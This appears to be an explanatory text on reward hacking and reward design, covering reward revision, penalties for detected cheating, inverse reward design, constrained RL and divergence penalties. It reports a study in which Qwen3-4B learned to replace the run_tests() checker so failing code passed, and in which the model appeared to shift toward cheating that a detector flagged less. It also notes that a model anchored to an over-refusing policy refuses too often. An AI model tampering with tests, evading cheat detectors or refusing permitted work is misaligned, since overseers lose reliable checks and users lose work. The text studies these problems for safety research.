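| Revised from scores alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised from scores and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised from scores, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

Most of the improvement over revising from scores alone came from the general list of mistakes, which the model could have used before any training. Diagnosing the particular failure may also have helped, but the remaining differences could be due to chance. Revision didn't always help. In a task with lava to avoid, agents succeeded less often with the revised reward (54.4 per cent) than without any added reward (64.4 per cent).

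In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave three models the list and a full description of the environment from the start. Across the two tasks in the table, revision raised the average success rate in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 5's first drafts already averaged 91.1 per cent with the locked door and 84.2 per cent in the corridor, which left less room for improvement. Its revised rewards reached 99.9 per cent on both.

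False warnings of hacking led the model to remove useful terms from the reward. The warning only makes sense when each episode either succeeds or fails, but two of the tasks involved simulated robots that had to run or hop as well as possible. Their success rate was always recorded as zero and their average reward was about 2,000, so the warning appeared after every test. On the hopping task, the model's rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the standard reward with the same total amount of training. Replacing the faulty warning didn't close the gap, and Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the hopping robot mainly needed more training.

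### Penalising detected cheating

A designer who can recognise cheating can also revise the reward to penalise it directly. *Steering RL Training* tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that earned reward for solving programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but the researchers had left a loophole that let the model replace this function with its own version. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, 79 per cent of its answers failed the real tests but passed its own.

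The researchers then flagged cheating answers during training and either deducted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or left the flagged answers out of the training update. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero. Leaving answers out reduced it only to 0.9 per cent, because some correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data. Under both methods, the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the loophole.

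The perfect detector checked answers against the real tests, which could have served as the reward in the first place. A more realistic detector makes mistakes. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, the penalty is 1 point, and the detector misjudges 10 per cent of honest answers and 10 per cent of cheating ones. A cheating answer always earns the point but loses it 90 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.1. If the model solves the problem honestly with probability s, an honest answer averages s − 0.1, because of false alarms. Cheating therefore scores higher on average on any problem that the model solves honestly less than 20 per cent of the time. With a detector that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, that limit rises to 60 per cent.

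A larger penalty can correct this. If the detector flags a fraction d of cheating answers and a fraction e of honest ones, honesty pays when the penalty P satisfies:

P > (1 − s) / (d − e)

For a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be above about 1.2 points with the better detector and 2.4 with the worse one.

In the experiments, a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time failed to prevent cheating in one of three runs, even with the penalty. A few cheating answers escaped detection, and cheating still earned more on average than not cheating, so training reinforced it.

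Accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a detector works, however. A detector that used the model's internal activity was right only about 80 per cent of the time, but the model didn't learn to cheat in any run with that detector's penalty. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was right about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95 per cent of cheating answers, and its penalty also kept cheating down.

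The judge's many false alarms made the model a worse programmer. The training algorithm gives each answer a single score, so a penalty on an honest solution discourages everything in it, including good code. Leaving flagged answers out of training harmed programming ability slightly less than penalising them at the same level of accuracy, but cheating rose above 20 per cent in four of those runs, compared with one run that used a penalty. In some runs, the model appeared to shift towards cheating that the detector was less likely to flag, so a fall in flagged answers doesn't prove that cheating has stopped.

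## Training methods that allow for a wrong reward

After revising a reward, a designer still trains the agent to maximise it, even if the new version contains mistakes. Some training methods instead assume that the reward is partly wrong. Inverse reward design infers what other rewards the designer might have meant, constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on bad outcomes, and a divergence penalty keeps the agent close to a policy that people already trust. Any of these methods can also cause an agent to stall.

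### The written reward as evidence

Suppose a designer tests a robot in a yard of dirt and grass and writes a reward that favours the dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive through the lava. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating the written reward only as evidence about what the designer wanted in the yard.

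They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is higher for a designer who is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

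For example, suppose a designer chooses between a reward that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. If the designer wants to protect the grass, the path is truly worth 5 points and the grass route 2. If not, they are worth 5 and 6. With β = 1, the probability that the designer writes the path reward is e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or 95 per cent, if they want to protect the grass, and e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶), or 27 per cent, if they don't care. If both kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, seeing the path reward raises the probability that the grass matters from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 78 per cent.

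The same reward provides no evidence about whether its designer fears lava. The yard has no lava, so the designer would write it either way.

The robot then samples several possible true rewards and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across them. If it averaged the samples instead, lava that might be worth −10 or +10 points would count as 0, and the robot would drive through it as before.

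### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. They counted how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but training had never tested the reward's weight for it. In another version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the written reward could drive into lava, mistaking it for the target. With inverse reward design, the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

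A harder version gave the robot 50 numbers for each square instead of the name of the terrain. The designer's reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, with no lava among them, so it gave lava an arbitrary score. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

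### Does a cautious robot stand still?

A robot that plans for the worst case will stand still if every route crosses something unfamiliar. Suppose reaching the goal earns 3 points, but the only route crosses gravel, which scores −5 under some sampled rewards and +1 under others. Crossing is worth −2 at worst, and staying put is worth 0, so the robot stays.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want this to happen in some cases. A worst-case planner needs a reference point from which to measure rewards, and one option is to give the robot's starting position a score of 0 under every sampled reward. The robot then tries to stay there whenever the samples disagree strongly. Another reference point, the mix of terrain the robot would have crossed in training, worked better in their tests. It makes the robot look for a route like the ones it took in training, and with only 5 per cent lava the robot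 could usually find one. This reference point wouldn't help at the gravel, because the training routes contained none and crossing would still have the lower worst-case score.

Even when the robot keeps moving, it avoids unfamiliar things that might be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that robots will need to ask the designer. If crossing the gravel is equally likely to be worth 4 points or −2, a robot that asks first can cross in the first case and stay in the second. It then averages 2 points, instead of the 0 it would get by staying without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 2 points' worth of the designer's effort.

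Mindermann, Shah and colleagues later added such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Their system asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. The designer can also say which of two bad behaviours is worse, which a single written reward doesn't reveal. This method did substantially better than the original in new environments, but its questions all concerned one training environment, so they might never cover gravel. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) asks about each new batch of environments and has the agent plan cautiously until it has learned the reward.

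In the method from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines them as evidence about one true reward. If the agent fails in a new environment, the designer could write a reward for it without changing the others.

All of this assumes that the written reward worked in training, which wasn't true of the parked car. If a crash penalty leaves a car parked in every training run, the method will infer that the designer probably wanted it parked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat designers' errors as random. But most participants in the experiment by Booth, Knox and colleagues set rewards by judging how good each state was, a habit that can lead many people to the same error.

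### Limits instead of penalty weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on how often something bad may happen and leaves the size of the penalty to the training algorithm. The agent maximises its expected return J_R while keeping an expected cost J_C within a limit d:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

For a limit of one collision per thousand trips, J_C is the average number of collisions per trip and d is 0.001. A common algorithm trains the agent on J_R − λJ_C and adjusts the penalty weight λ, called a multiplier, after each round:

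new λ = max(0, old λ + η(J_C − d))

η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments. If η is 1,000 and the car crashes on one trip in a hundred, the penalty for a crash rises by 9 points. Once the car crashes less often than the limit allows, the penalty falls again.

This saves the designer from guessing the weight. In the earlier example of a 1,000-metre trip, the probability of a crash was 0.0001 times the square of the speed, so a limit of one in a thousand means driving at about 3.2 metres per second. If arriving earns 50 points, that speed is best only if the crash penalty is about 15,760 points, which few designers would have guessed.

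Penalty weights are harder to guess when there are several requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, staying off forbidden ground and not running out of energy. They tried seven fixed weights for each requirement. With the first two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well, and with all three, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

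*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses adjustable weights to train a small self-driving car with limits on collisions and on straying from the centre of its lane. The printed update rule has the wrong sign and would lower a weight when the car broke the limit. In simulation, one version of the car drove 48 per cent further than a car trained with a fixed reward and had 0.17 collisions per episode instead of 0.38, which was still above the limit of 0.02. With a tighter lane limit, the car strayed less but covered less distance.

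### Meeting the limit by doing nothing

A car can meet any limit on collisions by staying parked. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls sending no motor commands the "trivial" safe policy and reports that other safe starting policies were hard to find for its simulated two-wheeled robot.

The car may also meet the limit by staying parked on most trips. If arriving earns 10 points instead of 50, a trip at 3.2 metres per second isn't worthwhile, because it loses about 32 points for time. The best policy within the limit is then to stay parked on about 96 per cent of trips and drive at 15 metres per second on the rest. Each drive has a 2.3 per cent chance of a crash, but the parked trips bring the average down to one in a thousand per trip. A limit per kilometre driven would rule out this policy, though a car that never drives would still comply.

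Under a fixed penalty, this car never drives slower than 15 metres per second, because it stays parked once the penalty passes about 138 points. An adjustable penalty can swing across that value, so the car alternates between driving too fast and staying parked. *Position* (2025), which argues for limits over fixed penalties, describes another case where none of the penalties tried meets the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent can break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

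A limit of zero makes stalling more likely. The cost can never fall below zero, so the multiplier can only rise, and a heavy penalty from the clumsy early stages of training stays in place after the agent has improved. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, compared their own method with ten others under a zero limit. In one task, a simulated robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal among hazards, so standing still would earn about 0. These are seven of the results:

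| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 |

The three safest methods in the table earned almost no reward or a negative one. Wagner and colleagues explain how this happens with CPO, which ignores the reward while the agent is over the limit and only reduces violations. Suppose the agent must pass through a junction to reach the goal, and one action there is safe but another isn't. Early in training, it sometimes takes the unsafe action, and the quickest way to reduce violations is to stop going to the junction. It then never learns to act safely there. SB-TRPO requires only 75 per cent of the largest reduction in violations possible in each update, which leaves some room to learn the task.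 But its robot still broke the rule in about a third of episodes, and the researchers recommend adding safeguards when such a robot is put into use.

The same trade-off can appear when a system learns safety rules from expert demonstrations. In a simulated car task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), one method reduced the cost of unsafe behaviour by 88 per cent, but its reward fell to −14.12. Another method reduced the cost by 76 per cent and earned a reward of −3.81.

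The designer can rule out doing nothing by also requiring success. If at least 95 per cent of trips must reach their destination, a parked car breaks that rule, and the weight on arriving rises until the car sets off. Roy and colleagues add a requirement of this kind, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero and expresses the whole task as constraints. An agent early in training may be unable to meet every requirement at once, and then the weights keep growing and can destabilise training. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the weights so that they always add up to 1.

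A limit also doesn't correct a faulty measurement. The reversing vacuum cleaner would satisfy any limit on registered bumps, because it has no sensor at the back.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

RLHF for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting version. Training maximises:

proxy return − α × KL divergence

α sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over all possible responses of:

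π(response) × ln(π(response) / π₀(response))

π is the new model's probability of giving the response and π₀ is the starting model's. If the two models agree on every response, the sum is zero.

Suppose the starting model gives a nonsensical answer 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above a sensible one. Without a penalty, training would lead the model to give the nonsensical answer every time. With the best trade-off, the model gives it 60 per cent of the time when α = 1 and 11 per cent when α = 2. The penalty limits the hacking, but a large enough error in the reward can still overcome it.

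*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, explains when such a penalty should work. It defines reward hacking as getting less true reward than a base policy by optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy meets. Without the correlation requirement, training on the exact opposite of the true reward would count as hacking, although nobody would have considered it a reasonable proxy. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the base policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. For example, average speed is a good sign of short commutes among ordinary drivers, because they don't stop on the ramp indefinitely.

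If r is that correlation, the researchers prove that:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of how much each reward varies under that policy (its standard deviation). χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to each state, and its actions there, differ from the base policy's. With μ and μ₀ for the shares of time that the new and base policies spend on each combination of state and action:

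χ² = sum of μ²/μ₀ − 1

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that gains 0.4 on the proxy with a χ² of 0.25 is guaranteed to gain at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125 in true reward. A policy that gains 1 on the proxy with a χ² of 4 has no such guarantee, even though its proxy gain is larger, because the formula gives (1 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = −0.25.

The researchers recommend penalising the square root of χ² instead of the KL divergence, because it rises much faster for behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. These are the two measures for a model that gives a nonsensical answer half the time:

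| How often the base model gives it | KL divergence | Square root of χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 50 |

They also compare which states the policies visit, because small changes in action can add up. A robot with a 0.1 per cent chance per step of taking a one-way exit has about a 10 per cent chance of leaving within 100 steps. Raising the chance per step to 1 per cent barely changes the robot's action probabilities, but it raises the chance of leaving within 100 steps to 63 per cent. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing visits is equivalent to comparing actions.

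A network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart provides an estimate of χ². The researchers used this penalty in five tasks, three of them adapted from the simulators that Pan and colleagues used. In their version of the diabetes task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours cheap treatment. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and diabetes:

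| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. The KL penalty prevented the collapse but brought almost no improvement in the epidemic task and none in the diabetes task. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The χ² penalty on visits seemed to work over a wider range of strengths.

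The base policy can also limit how much the agent improves. In the epidemic, training with the χ² penalty achieved only a small part of the improvement that training on the true reward did. If the base policy never drives, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, so the agent stays parked. Similarly, a language model that has to stay close to a model that refuses too often will probably refuse too often as well.

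### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues' theorem that nearly every proxy is hackable applies to tasks with a finite number of states and actions. It covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

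This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, after discounting. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 1 for each time the robot lets somebody pass, while the proxy gives 1 and 0.5. A change in policy that adds two metres of progress but lets people pass three fewer times raises the proxy return by 0.5 points and lowers the true return by 1. An open set of policies contains small changes in every direction, so it includes some pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

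Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning those within any fixed margin of the best score. It also holds for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose a robot chooses which rooms to clean, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly scores the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the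 kitchen alone. To find an unhackable proxy, a designer would therefore need to know how the true reward ranks the policies.

When designers revise a reward after each failed test, they compare a finite list of behaviours, and the revised reward may well rank them correctly. Training then searches a much larger set of policies, where the reward can still rank a worse policy above a better one, however many failures the designer has fixed.

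Revising the reward can still help, because a reversal does harm only if the agent finds it during training and the loss of true reward is large. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this revision. People compare episodes from the newly trained policy with episodes from a reference policy, and a network learns a correction to add to the original reward. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the training objective favors lowering the rejected episode's score over raising the other's, on the assumption that most hacking comes from rewards that are too generous. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats. On tasks from Pan and colleagues' experiments, this method took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

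Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies an agent can learn, limit how hard it optimises, or stop relying on reward maximisation. For learned rewards, they recommend training a policy on the reward in a controlled setting and testing the policy itself before deploying it.
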